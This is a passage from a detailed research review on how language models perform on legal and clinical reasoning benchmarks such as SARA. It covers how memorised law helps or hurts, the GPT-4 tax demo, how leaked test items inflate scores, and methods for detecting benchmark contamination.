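In 2023, Blair-Stanek and colleagues measured how much of the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, GPT-3 had retained. They gave the model the text of 530 sections, ten from each of the Code's 53 titles, and asked where each came from. GPT-3 named the right title and section for 13% of them, and the right title but the wrong section for another 50%. It named both correctly for eight of the nine edited sections in SARA, which is unsurprising because these sections are central to personal taxes and people often write about them.

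Reciting the law was much harder for GPT-3. Given a title and section number, it never reproduced the text exactly. It wrote convincing statutory prose, often with the gist of some other section. Blair-Stanek and colleagues ranked every section in the title by its similarity to GPT-3's answer, then scored where the requested section fell in that ranking. A score of 0 means the requested section was the closest match, and a model that ignored the section number would average 0.5. GPT-3 averaged 0.48.

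Its memory was therefore a poor substitute for the statute on SARA. These are its results on the 100 entailment test cases:

| Prompt | With the statute | Without the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 71% | 38% |
| Zero-shot, "Let's think step by step" | 65% | 49% |
| Ten worked examples | 57% | 57% |

In one case, GPT-3 was asked, without being given the statute, whether Alice's brother Bob fell under section 152(d)(2)(A). Its output described this provision as covering a "brother or sister by whole or half blood". But that provision covers children and their descendants, while siblings come under subparagraph (B). The output roughly matched the section's subject, but SARA's questions depend on the exact subparagraph.

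*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) describes a 50-question test in which models identify whether a provision belongs to a civil code or to the older statute that the code replaced. Recent models did well on this test but poorly when they had to apply the right version of the law to a case. The paper concludes that missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of those failures. This is consistent with SARA, where a model can also know the law and fail to apply it.

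### One tax case where knowledge helps and hurts

SARA changes some parts of the tax code and keeps others, so real tax knowledge can help with one step of a case and cause an error in the next. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) discusses a case that OpenAI used to demonstrate GPT-4 in March 2023. The case involves a married couple, Alice and Bob, who file jointly and take the standard deduction. Their incomes for 2018 are $36,991 and $41,990.

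Knowing the real law helps a model get the standard deduction right. SARA keeps the paragraph that raised the deduction for 2018, so the correct figure is $24,000 both in SARA and in reality. A model that remembers this figure can check its reading of the statute against it. This matters because GPT-4 got the standard deduction wrong in seven of the 22 SARA cases where its calculated tax was off by at least 10%. Every $1,000 missing from the deduction would add $280 to Alice and Bob's tax bill.

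The deduction leaves a taxable income of $54,981. Here the real law becomes a hindrance, because SARA omits the lower tax rates that Congress introduced for 2018 and keeps those of the 1990s:

- SARA's rates: $5,535 + 28% of ($54,981 − $36,900) = $10,597.68
- Real 2018 rates: $1,905 + 12% of ($54,981 − $19,050) = $6,216.72

SARA's official answer is $10,598. A model that answers $6,216.72 gives the correct tax bill for a real couple, but is marked wrong under *LegalBench*'s 10% rule and under exact scoring. SARA's original rule would accept the answer because the $4,381 error is below the $5,000 allowance, so that rule can't show whether a model used the rates it was given.

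In a demonstration, GPT-4 had SARA's statutes in its prompt and calculated a couple's tax as $10,597.68, which the presenter treated as their real tax bill. Blair-Stanek and colleagues got the same answer in three repeat runs. When they restored a missing paragraph on the 2018 rates, GPT-4 answered $6,216.72. The change shows that GPT-4 used the statutes in its prompt, and makes it unlikely that it had simply memorised SARA's published answer.

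General tax knowledge may have misled GPT-4 in another case. Alice and Bob file jointly, Bob has no income, and the question is whether Alice can receive an exemption for him under section 151(b). GPT-4 answered yes, but the subsection allows this only if the couple does not file jointly. On real returns before 2018, couples who filed jointly got two exemptions because each spouse counted as a taxpayer. A model that had learned the usual result could easily miss the condition, though Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe the mistake simply as a misreading. In their test, GPT-4 got 67% of the 276 yes-or-no cases right, far below the 86.8% that Nananukul and colleagues quote for it.

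### Whether models follow memory or the supplied text

Studies disagree about whether models follow their memory or their prompt when the two conflict. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, cites work from 2021 in which models relied too much on memory, and later work in which they mostly followed the documents. It also cites a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues that may reconcile these findings. In that study, models followed a text that contradicted their memory when it was the only evidence, but favoured their memory when the prompt contained evidence for both sides. A SARA prompt contains only the edited statutes, so on this account most models should follow them. This is consistent with results from 2026, when Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed numbers in SARA's statutes and the exact-tax scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro fell by only three to six points.

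This tendency to accept the supplied text would be a weakness elsewhere. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, found that models tend to follow false but authoritative-looking legal references over what they learned in training. A legal assistant should object when given an outdated tax table, but a model scores well on SARA by applying effectively outdated statutes without objection.

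Lawyers already distinguish recalling a rule from applying it, and *LegalBench* lists them as different types of legal reasoning. SARA tests application, so points earned by recall are a flaw in the test, although the same recall would be useful in tax practice. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* makes a similar contrast with mathematics tests, which rely on universal rules of arithmetic that a model is expected to have learned in training.

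Background knowledge is more legitimate in the clinical sets, because the wording of a trial report alone can't settle the NLI4CT items that Jullien and colleagues class as clinical reasoning. Contracts fall somewhere between. Interpreting them requires knowledge of legal terms, but a model's answers shouldn't depend on clauses that are common in other contracts and missing from the one being read.

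### Practice with the question format

A model can also become familiar with the NLI task itself. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) argues that a model is no longer doing a task zero-shot if its training data included examples of that task, even if none of them came from the test.

They looked for this effect by comparing dates. They tested 12 models, from early versions of GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets, including several NLI sets, which gave 192 pairs of model and dataset. In 136 pairs, the dataset came out before the model's data collection ended, so the model could have trained on it. In the other 56, the dataset came out later. For each pair, they checked whether the model did better than always choosing the most common label.

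Models were much more likely to beat that baseline on the older datasets than on the newer ones, and the difference was significant at the 99% level both zero-shot and few-shot. Li and Flanigan excluded the newer datasets for which a model could produce training examples on request. In the remaining 51 model-dataset pairs, the model beat the baseline significantly only once.

To test whether newer datasets were harder, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models and checked the rest with fine-tuned models. The accuracy of these models had no relation to a dataset's release year (R² = 0.001). It is still impossible to tell from the dates what the models had learned, because a dataset that was online early enough could have supplied its format, its training examples or its test answers.

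Li and Flanigan also searched the fine-tuning data of two models built on Meta's LLaMA. Vicuna's data had 33 examples in the format of RTE, an older NLI set, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on it. They found no examples of NLI4Wills, a 2022 set about legal wills, and Vicuna scored 11.6 points lower than LLaMA on that set. But Vicuna also gained 10.3 points on a question-answering set with no examples in its data, so practice with a format and score are only weakly related. All 12 models were trained on data collected by about 2022, so the results provide little evidence of how much format practice helps current models.

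Madaan and colleagues tested base models, which had no chat training, on five general NLI sets. The models did poorly zero-shot on four of them. One solved example in the prompt improved accuracy considerably, and going beyond three or four examples added little. A single example can't teach a model to understand English, so it must mainly show the model what kind of answer to give. Practice with the format therefore removes a handicap, and users want models that can follow the instructions for a task. The advantage is unfair mostly in comparisons, such as when an evaluator compares a model that has had this practice with one that hasn't and attributes the whole gap to reasoning.

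An experiment with legal training data also suggests that much of the gain comes from training on general instructions. In *LawInstruct*, Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) turned 58 legal datasets into almost 12 million instructions with answers and used them to train versions of Flan-T5, a small open model. In one comparison on *LegalBench*, further training on general instructions raised the average score from 48.3 to 56.0. Mixing in the legal instructions raised it to 59.1, while training on the legal instructions alone lowered it.

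The wording of the instructions seems to matter too. Scores improved on the ContractNLI tasks, where *LawInstruct* and *LegalBench* use similar instructions. They fell by about ten points on tasks from CUAD, another contract dataset, where the two use very different instructions. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that this mismatch caused the drop.

### The test sets in public training collections

*LawInstruct* includes ContractNLI, so a model trained on *LawInstruct* practises the format and can also learn the usual answer to each of the 17 hypotheses from the labelled training contracts. An evaluator could still call a later ContractNLI test zero-shot, although the model would have had much the same preparation as the fine-tuned BERT.

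*Exploring the Effectiveness of Instruction Tuning in Biomedical Language Processing* (2024) uses MedNLI as the NLI part of a training set for biomedical models. *BioMistral-NLU* (2024) instead uses SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI) for its NLI part because few medical NLI sets are public. A model learns the three labels from those two sets, which contain no clinical notes.

*Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024) reports that Llama 3 scored 63.85% on MedNLI, while a medical model of the same family, trained on the large instruction collection MedS-Ins, scored 86.71%, about the same as GPT-4 (86.63%). The gain could come from medical knowledge, from practice with the task format or, if MedS-Ins includes them, from MedNLI's own training pairs. The medical model also started from a version of Llama 3 that already had medical training, so the 23-point gain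 can't all be attributed to MedS-Ins.

Such collections may include SARA and NLI4CT, but this is not established. Anyone can download both with their answers, as with ContractNLI, and a developer could add them to a private training set without announcing it.

MedNLI requires certification to access, so a general web crawl is less likely to have picked up the patients' notes. GPT-4's score of 86.63% suggests that a model can do well on clinical premises it has probably never read. Despite the restriction, a model can still learn medicine from textbooks and practise the task format on SNLI. Certified researchers can also train models on the labelled pairs, as the biomedical collection shows.

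## Leaked test items and how much they raise scores

Contamination means that a test's items, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. A model trained on SARA's answers, and not just on the tax code, can earn points without applying any tax rules. Contamination raises scores most when the items include their labels, since a tax case without its answer reveals little.

### Routes into the training data

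*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists several ways test items can reach a model: web crawls can pick up the test's repository, blog posts and teaching materials can repeat its questions, fine-tuning collections can include similar questions, and developers can deliberately train on the test to climb a leaderboard.

SARA has been free to download from Johns Hopkins University since 2020, with each case in its own short file. The file for tax_case_9 has the facts on line 2 and the correct tax on line 5. The official download is a compressed archive, which a web crawler might skip, but users can unpack it and post the files elsewhere.

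Collections that republish tests add more copies of the items. *LegalBench* includes SARA's 100 tax cases and 14 of ContractNLI's 17 hypotheses, so a developer who removes the original datasets from the training data has to remove the *LegalBench* versions too. Its ContractNLI items contain a clause instead of a whole contract, so a search for long matching passages could miss them. All 5,500 test statements in NLI4CT's 2024 edition derive from the 500 in the 2023 edition, so training on the new edition would expose a model to about eleven forms of each old statement.

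Research papers also print test items, often with an explanation of the right answer. Blair-Stanek and colleagues, for instance, reproduce the SARA case on section 151(b) and explain why its answer is "false". A paper usually exposes only a few items this way.

Fine-tuning data can contain a test by accident, even when the developer has tried to filter it out. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published training data of the model Olmo 3 contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test. Olmo 3's developers had reported scores on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the mistake.

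### Paraphrases and equivalent items

Soft contamination is harder to find because the training item shares the test item's content but not its wording. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In SARA's sample case, Alice and Bob married in 2012 and legally separated in 2017, and the question is whether section 7703(a)(2) applies to Alice for 2012. A soft duplicate might have Carol and Dan marry in 2009 and separate in 2015, and ask about Carol for 2010. A model that learns to compare the dates in one case can answer the other.

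Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of text for such duplicates, covering all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data. They used a language model to classify the closest matches and found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. In a manual check of 190 pairs, the model labeled as duplicates at most 5.5% of those the researchers considered different.

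Standard filters would have missed nearly all of these duplicates. The team reproduced several developers' published filters, including those used for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

These rates are a poor guide to legal or clinical tests. The same search found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems. Many programmers have written a function to flatten a nested list, which is one of the MBPP exercises, but few people write short cases about the federal unemployment tax. A developer who generates synthetic tax questions for training could quickly add many such cases.

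### The SARA case in the GPT-4 launch

In a livestream on March 14, 2023, OpenAI showed GPT-4 working out the 2018 tax of a couple, Alice and Bob. The presenter supplied roughly 16 pages of tax law and seven sentences of facts about the couple and their son Charlie.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues recognised the seven sentences as their own. The sentences match tax_case_9 word for word, including a percent sign at the start of the line, which marks a comment in Prolog and has no use in a question to a chatbot. The tax code on screen also came from SARA. Section 63(c) skipped paragraph (4), which the dataset's creators had cut, and the text included two sections on unemployment tax that were irrelevant to the couple's bill.

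Libin Zhang pointed out in *Tax Notes* that GPT-4's answer was wrong under real law. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think OpenAI missed the error because the answer matched the one in SARA's file.

They then tested GPT-4 on the whole dataset. It got 67% of the yes-or-no cases right. On the 100 questions about tax owed, it came within 10% of the correct amount on 76, within 1% on 46 and within a dollar on 31. It declined to answer two. The livestream case was one of the 31, so OpenAI had demonstrated the model on a question it handled unusually well.

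The team also read GPT-4's reasoning in the 22 cases where it was off by at least 10% and found no arithmetic errors. In ten cases GPT-4 misread section 151 as removing the personal exemption for years between 2010 and 2017, although the statute removes it only from 2018 to 2025. In two it ignored the unemployment tax on wages that Alice had paid.

The episode shows that someone at OpenAI knew the dataset and had copied from the file that contains the answer, but not that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on SARA. The presenter could have taken the example from a file that was never in the training data. GPT-4 is also unlikely to have memorised much of the set, because it got two-thirds of the amounts wrong by more than a dollar.

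Later models could still have learned the answers, and the livestream, which had over three million views, drew attention to the case. But GPT-4o, released after the livestream, got only 10.42% of the amounts exactly right in Kordjamshidi and colleagues' test. If SARA's answers were in its training data, it retained few of them.

### How much a leak can add

A simple formula gives the effect of a leak on a score. Let c be the share of test items that the model has seen in training, m its accuracy on those items, and a its clean accuracy, meaning the accuracy it would have had without the leak. Then

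observed accuracy = c·m + (1 − c)·a

The leak adds c(m − a) to the score. Since m can't exceed 1, it adds at most c(1 − a).

Suppose a model would score 90% on SARA's yes-or-no cases without a leak, but has seen half of them and remembers those answers. Its score rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%, a gain of five points. If it would score 10% on the tax amounts, the same leak raises that score to 55%, a gain of 45 points. Guessing scores 50% on a two-label test, so a competent model is already near the top, and most of the answers it remembers are ones it would have got right anyway.

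The formula also gives an upper limit on how much GPT-4 memorised. If it recalled some answers and guessed the rest, its 67% accuracy on the yes-or-no cases would mean it had memorised about 35% of them (0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.5). If it also worked out some answers from the statutes, the memorised share would be smaller.

For a very high score, this reasoning is less reassuring, because evaluators see the observed accuracy and not the clean one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.85% on SARA's yes-or-no cases. The table shows what its clean accuracy would be if it had seen a given share of the cases and remembered all of those:

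| Share of cases seen | Clean accuracy | Points added by the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.9% | 0 |
| 25% | 93.1% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 89.7% | 5.2 |
| 75% | 79.4% | 15.5 |
| 90% | 48.5% | 46.4 |

A leak of less than half the cases would hardly affect scores, but a leak of nine-tenths could lift a model from guessing to first place. A leak that large is plausible because anyone who copies the dataset probably copies all of it. The claim that a two-label test leaves little room for inflation therefore needs separate evidence that accuracy without leakage is high, such as results on altered items.

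The value of c also depends on which items the evaluator scores. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes the share of a test that went into training from the share of the scored items that the model has seen. If a developer trains a model on SARA's 176 official training cases and none of its 100 test cases, which is a normal use of the dataset, c is zero when an evaluator scores only the test cases and 64% when the evaluator scores all 276. Kordjamshidi and colleagues scored 272 cases from both parts, so even legitimate training on SARA could have raised the scores they reported.

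Some published estimates of score inflation rest on an assumption about how much leaked questions help. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and flagged 13.8% of them. They multiplied this share by the models' accuracy and by a fixed factor of 0.4, which gave an estimated average gain of four points. They did not compare a model that had seen the questions with one that hadn't, so they did not measure the gain.

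### Experiments that leak items on purpose

Researchers measure the effect of leaked test items directly by training one model with the items and a similar model without them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, using Qwen2.5-7B and six tests of mathematics and science. The clean model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. The contaminated model trained on 13,735 examples, made up of 10,000 ordinary ones and three copies of every test question with worked solutions from a stronger model.

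The contaminated model averaged 53.27% and the clean one 42.47%, a gain of 10.8 points. A third model, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.18%. The leak therefore raised the average more than half as much as training on 80 times as much clean data did. However, the average weights all six tests equally, and two of them have only 30 questions, so the gain on any one test is uncertain.

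*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolated the effect of knowing an answer more strictly. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values to fill in. A private list determined which value was correct, and nothing in the task revealed it, so a model without the list could only guess. Singh then trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model, and taught each adapter in a pair the answers to a different half of the tasks. Because the two adapters were compared on the same task, any difference in their scores could not be due to the leaked tasks being easier.

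| Model and task type | Without the answers | With the answers | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

The gains are real but small, given that the model had seen every answer 64 times. If a model recalls some answers and guesses the rest, the largest gain corresponds to recalling about one answer in seven, so exposure doesn't guarantee a high m. Singh used adapter scales between 0.28 and 0.44, which presumably weakened what the adapters had learned, so the size of the gains may depend on that choice.

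Spiesberger and colleagues asked whether training on some items of a test also helps with the others. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half of each test, with worked reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, and then scored both halves:

| Test | Before | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Rewritten: seen half | Rewritten: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
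| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether or not the training items were exact copies. The paper calls this gain shallow generalization because scores on a related detective-story test stayed flat. That comparison is weak, since Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective stories both before and after training. Some of the gain may also come from Claude's reasoning, because a better teacher raised scores further. On ZebraLogic, the rewritten puzzles barely raised accuracy, and one version lowered it by almost nine points.

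In the MuSR result, training on leaked items also raised accuracy on unseen items, which the mixture formula assumes does not happen. Someone who compared the leaked and unseen halves only after training would find almost no difference and conclude that the leak had no effect, although the overall score had risen by 20 points.

In a further experiment, the team used a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, and applied this rate to MuSR by putting 500 rewritten items into a set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the 11.4-point difference arose because the clean model got worse during training. The rate is realistic for each item, but the training set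 is still heavily contaminated because 5% of its examples imitate one test.

### What changes the size of the effect

Leaked test items raise scores much more when they are repeated many times in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum.

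Larger models tend to gain more from the same leak. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this in models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, all tiny by current standards. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024, a different Singh from the one in *LeakScale*) found a similar trend in models with up to 65 billion parameters in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. They searched the training data for matching text and compared each model's score on a whole test with its score on the items without matches. The difference estimates c(m − a). For the largest Llama 1 model, it was 18 points on a programming test and 25 on a set of difficult language tasks. These estimates could be too high if the matching items were also easier. In *LeakScale*, the larger model gained more than the smaller one on database queries but less on Python.

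Later training can reduce the score gain from leaked test items, but it doesn't always. When Schaeffer and colleagues continued pretraining on fresh text, the advantage of contaminated models shrank. Wang and colleagues instead leaked half of each test during fine-tuning, which raised the average score by 8.82 points. Four more passes over clean data didn't lower the score, and after brief reinforcement learning the model still scored 7.14 points above the clean one. A test that leaks into fine-tuning data may therefore inflate scores for longer than a stray copy in pretraining data.

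Leaked items raise scores more on harder tests, where models have more room to improve. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, accuracy rose from 21.67% to 40% on olympiad qualifying problems from 2025 but stayed at 77.5% on an easier competition. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which already reasoned well, gained nothing on average from training on a mix of clean examples and test items (54.42% before, 53.72% after). Singh and colleagues likewise found that no model measurably benefited on two commonsense tests, COPA and SIQA, even though up to about half the items had matches in the training data.

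The studies disagree about whether rewording leaked items removes the gains. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, rewording the problems but keeping their numbers eliminated the gains, so the models had memorised strings of text. In *LeakScale*, almost all of the gains survived paraphrasing, but each paraphrased task kept the code that linked it to its answer, so a model could use the code to find the answer and ignore the rest of the task. A tax case has no such code, so the MuSR results are a better guide to how paraphrasing SARA might affect scores.

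### From mathematics tests to NLI

None of these experiments leaked NLI items. Spiesberger and colleagues list one earlier contamination study that included SNLI (Magar and Schwartz, 2022), but its model had only 0.3 billion parameters. Madaan and colleagues studied overlap with training data in larger models, but they probably measured exposure to premises, not labels.

A label should be easier to memorise than a mathematical solution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that long solutions are harder to reproduce because the model has to follow the memorised text for hundreds of words, and random sampling often makes it deviate. An NLI answer can be a single word, so fewer than 100 copies of a test item might be enough for a model to reproduce its label. A model that writes out its reasoning first could still reach a different label.

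What a model would learn from leaked test items depends on how the test set is designed. Leaked ContractNLI labels reveal the usual answer to each hypothesis, which should help with contracts the model has never seen, much as on MuSR. SARA's cases come in pairs with similar facts and opposite answers, so a model that vaguely remembered one case might give the same answer for the other and lose a point.

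Clean accuracy is higher on these sets than on the mathematics tests, so the gains are easier to compare as a share of the clean model's errors. Wang and colleagues' leak removed about 19% of those errors, the realistic dose on MuSR removed 23% to 31%, and the leaks in *LeakScale* removed 4% to 14%. If a leak had the same proportional effect on a model with 90% clean accuracy on SARA's yes-or-no cases, it would add between 0.4 and about three percentage points. For a model with 80% clean accuracy on ContractNLI, it would add about one to six points.

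This conversion is rough, and a test copied hundreds of times into the training data could raise scores far more. Leaks of the size in these experiments would not lift a model that reads statutes poorly to 95%, but they could easily change the order of the leading models, since only 2.2 points separate first place from fifth on SARA. Leaks could raise scores on the tax amounts more. A leak that removed 31% of the errors would lift a model from 10% to about 38%, and a heavier one could account for much of GPT-5.1's 82%, so the model needs retesting on questions with changed incomes and rates.

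## Detecting whether a model has seen the test items

The effect of a leak depends on how many of the test's items the model has seen, and outsiders usually can't look that up. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, checked the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard and found that none of the developers had disclosed the full training data. They also reviewed 50 papers on detection. The main methods differ in what the tester needs:

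| Method | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for matching strings | The training data | Misses paraphrases and flags public source texts |
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gives each word | Often no better than chance |
| Completing an item | The model's answers | Models rarely recite, and some refuse |
| Multiple-choice quiz | The model's answers and reworded items | A model may spot the original by its style |
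| Comparison with a reference test | Scores of many models on two tests | Misses leaks that raise both scores |

### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own training data for a test's items. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta searched for matching eight-token sequences, the method that Madaan and colleagues later applied to NLI sets. Meta then estimated how much the flagged items raised the score. On SQuAD (reading comprehension) and MATH, Meta flagged many items using a low threshold but found no gain in score. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, the search flagged so many items that Meta couldn't get a good estimate.

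Madaan and colleagues had the same problem with ANLI, an NLI dataset written to fool models. Almost every item shared at least one eight-token sequence with the training data. The estimated gain rose sharply at the lowest threshold, but they attributed this to the very small number of clean items left for comparison. A search for SARA's cases would probably produce false matches too, since many repeat phrases from the tax code.

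*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes searches that match only a test's inputs from those that also match its labels. For ContractNLI and NLI4CT, a search that finds the contract or trial report has found a public document that doesn't include the labels.

Outside researchers can run these searches only on models with open training data. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) limits its main experiments to such models for this reason. Its search of OLMo-2's training data flagged 21% of a document collection that the researchers had thought was unpublished. For closed models, the public mostly depends on the developers, who ran most of the contamination checks listed in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023).

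### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it should assign higher probabilities to text from its training data than to new text. The simplest test averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a passage. A refinement, Min-K%, averages only those of the least likely tokens. In a SARA case, one of these might be an arbitrary income such as $41,990, which should get a higher probability from a model that has memorised the case than from one that hasn't.

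Tests for whether a model has seen particular text often fail. Fu and colleagues tried three of the assumptions behind these tests on datasets that developers had used in pretraining, and found that detection could be no better than random guessing. They suggest that models may learn the general features of a kind of text without memorising individual examples. Some earlier tests may have succeeded by detecting the date of the text rather than whether the model had seen it, because researchers had compared Wikipedia articles about events before and after the model's training.

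Other versions compare an item's probability with that of a slightly altered copy, or with the probability from a second model that hasn't seen the item. Several studies in the review found these no better. Oren and colleagues instead shuffle the order of a dataset's items. If a model assigns the published order a higher probability than the shuffled ones, it has probably seen the file. This test can't show which items the model remembers, and it may not suit SARA, whose cases come in separate files with no fixed order. Many closed models don't provide the necessary probabilities.

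### Asking for the rest of an item

Testers can also give a model the start of an item and ask for the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, use two prompts. The guided prompt names the item's dataset and split, and the general prompt does not. If the guided completions are clearly closer to the real text, naming the dataset probably helped the model recall that text. Their best-performing rule uses only the guided prompt and flags a dataset when at least one of ten completions matches exactly or at least two nearly match.

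This rule agreed with human experts' verdicts 92% to 100% of the time, but the experts were judging the same completions and didn't know what was in the training data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on three datasets provided a better check, and the method detected all three. It also flagged GPT-4 as having seen WNLI, a small general NLI dataset.

In one WNLI item, a dog chases a cat, which runs up a tree, and the premise ends with "It waited at the top." The label is entailment, and GPT-4's guided completion matched the real hypothesis, "The cat waited at the top." But WNLI hypotheses typically repeat part of the premise with a noun in place of the pronoun, so a model that knew this format could write the same sentence without having seen the item. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) discusses false positives and false negatives in such tests and cites a 2025 paper by Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, *Language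 Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

Missed leaks are probably the larger problem. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models recited a text only after seeing it repeatedly in training. Some models also refuse to recite text. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed, word for word, a training item from IMDB, a set of film reviews, but the November version declined because the text was copyrighted.

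In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) measured how much the completion test misses. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets, then tested 100 of them. The completion test found at most one, while a multiple-choice quiz, which only requires the model to recognise the text, found between 70 and 87.

### The quiz applied to SARA

Kordjamshidi and colleagues gave this quiz to recent models in their May 2026 study of SARA. It works as follows:

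1. **Rewording.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes four versions of a SARA item, replacing a few ordinary words with synonyms. It must keep names, dates, amounts, section numbers, legal terms and the answer label.
2. **Measuring position bias.** The tested model sees the four rewordings as options A to D, with "None of the provided options" as E. It has to pick the option that exactly matches an item in SARA. The right answer is always E, so any other choice is a mistake. A position from A to D that the model chooses less often than chance (one time in five) is "non-preferred".
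3. **Inserting the original.** The real SARA item replaces the rewording in a non-preferred position, and the model takes the quiz again. The testers repeat this for each non-preferred position.
4. **Scoring.** The testers take the position where the model found the original most often and correct the result for position bias.

Golchin and Surdeanu's results for GPT-4 on a set of news articles show why the second step matters. With no original among the options, GPT-4 chose A 29 times out of 100 and E 71 times. If the testers had put the originals at A, those 29 choices would have looked like recognition. They put the originals at B, C and D instead, and GPT-4 found 88, 80 and 75 of them, respectively.

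The correction uses Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of originals the model finds in its best position, and p_e is how often it chose that position when the original was absent. Kordjamshidi and colleagues don't publish these two values, but their estimates for Gemini 3 Pro fit p_o = 0.92 and p_e = 0.16:

κ = (0.92 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.76 / 0.84 = 0.905

This gives the published range of 90.5% to 92.0%. They describe both ends of the range as values of κ, but for all 13 models the numbers fit Golchin and Surdeanu's original scheme, in which the upper end is the uncorrected p_o. Nine of these models also have published accuracies for direct answering on the yes-or-no cases:

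| Model | Estimated contamination | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0% | 94.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8–82.0% | 90.44% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 67.1–73.0% | 89.71% |
| o4-mini | 56.6–64.0% | 93.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61.0% | 93.01% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9–57.0% | 93.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9–44.0% | 89.34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0% | 85.66% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29.0% | 83.46% |

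The ranges don't include sampling error. The upper ends are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per quiz. With that many, chance could move a result near 70% by about nine points either way.

### The link with accuracy

Kordjamshidi and colleagues call contamination "strongly associated" with accuracy on the yes-or-no cases. Across the nine models, the correlation between the lower estimate of contamination and accuracy is 0.70, but much of it comes from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which rank lowest on both. Without those two, the correlation falls to 0.30, which is weak evidence of a relationship with only seven models. GPT-5.1 has a much lower estimate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but is more than three points more accurate.

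They also report that the association seems weaker for tax amounts and is weak when the models translate the cases to Prolog. Their published scores don't bear this out for the first two rows below:

| Task | Correlation with lower contamination estimate (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Tax amounts, direct answering | 0.76 |
| Yes-or-no cases, translation to Prolog | 0.75 |
| Yes-or-no cases, direct answering | 0.70 |
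| Tax amounts, translation to Prolog | 0.48 |

With only nine models, the differences between these correlations could easily be due to chance (the 95% range for 0.70 runs from about 0.07 to 0.93). The high Prolog correlation is still hard to explain by contamination, because a memorised "entailment" label is of little use to a model that has to write out the facts of a case as code. The models might also have memorised SARA's hand-written Prolog, but a simpler possibility is that strong models do better on all of these tasks, including the quiz. However, accuracy rises only about half as steeply with the contamination estimate under Prolog as under direct answering, so memorised labels may still have some effect.

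### Whether the quiz measures memory

The quiz works only if a model cannot identify the original without having memorized it. A strong model might instead identify it because the reworded versions read slightly unnaturally. Newer models tend to be both stronger and trained on more data, so they would be expected to find more originals under either explanation.

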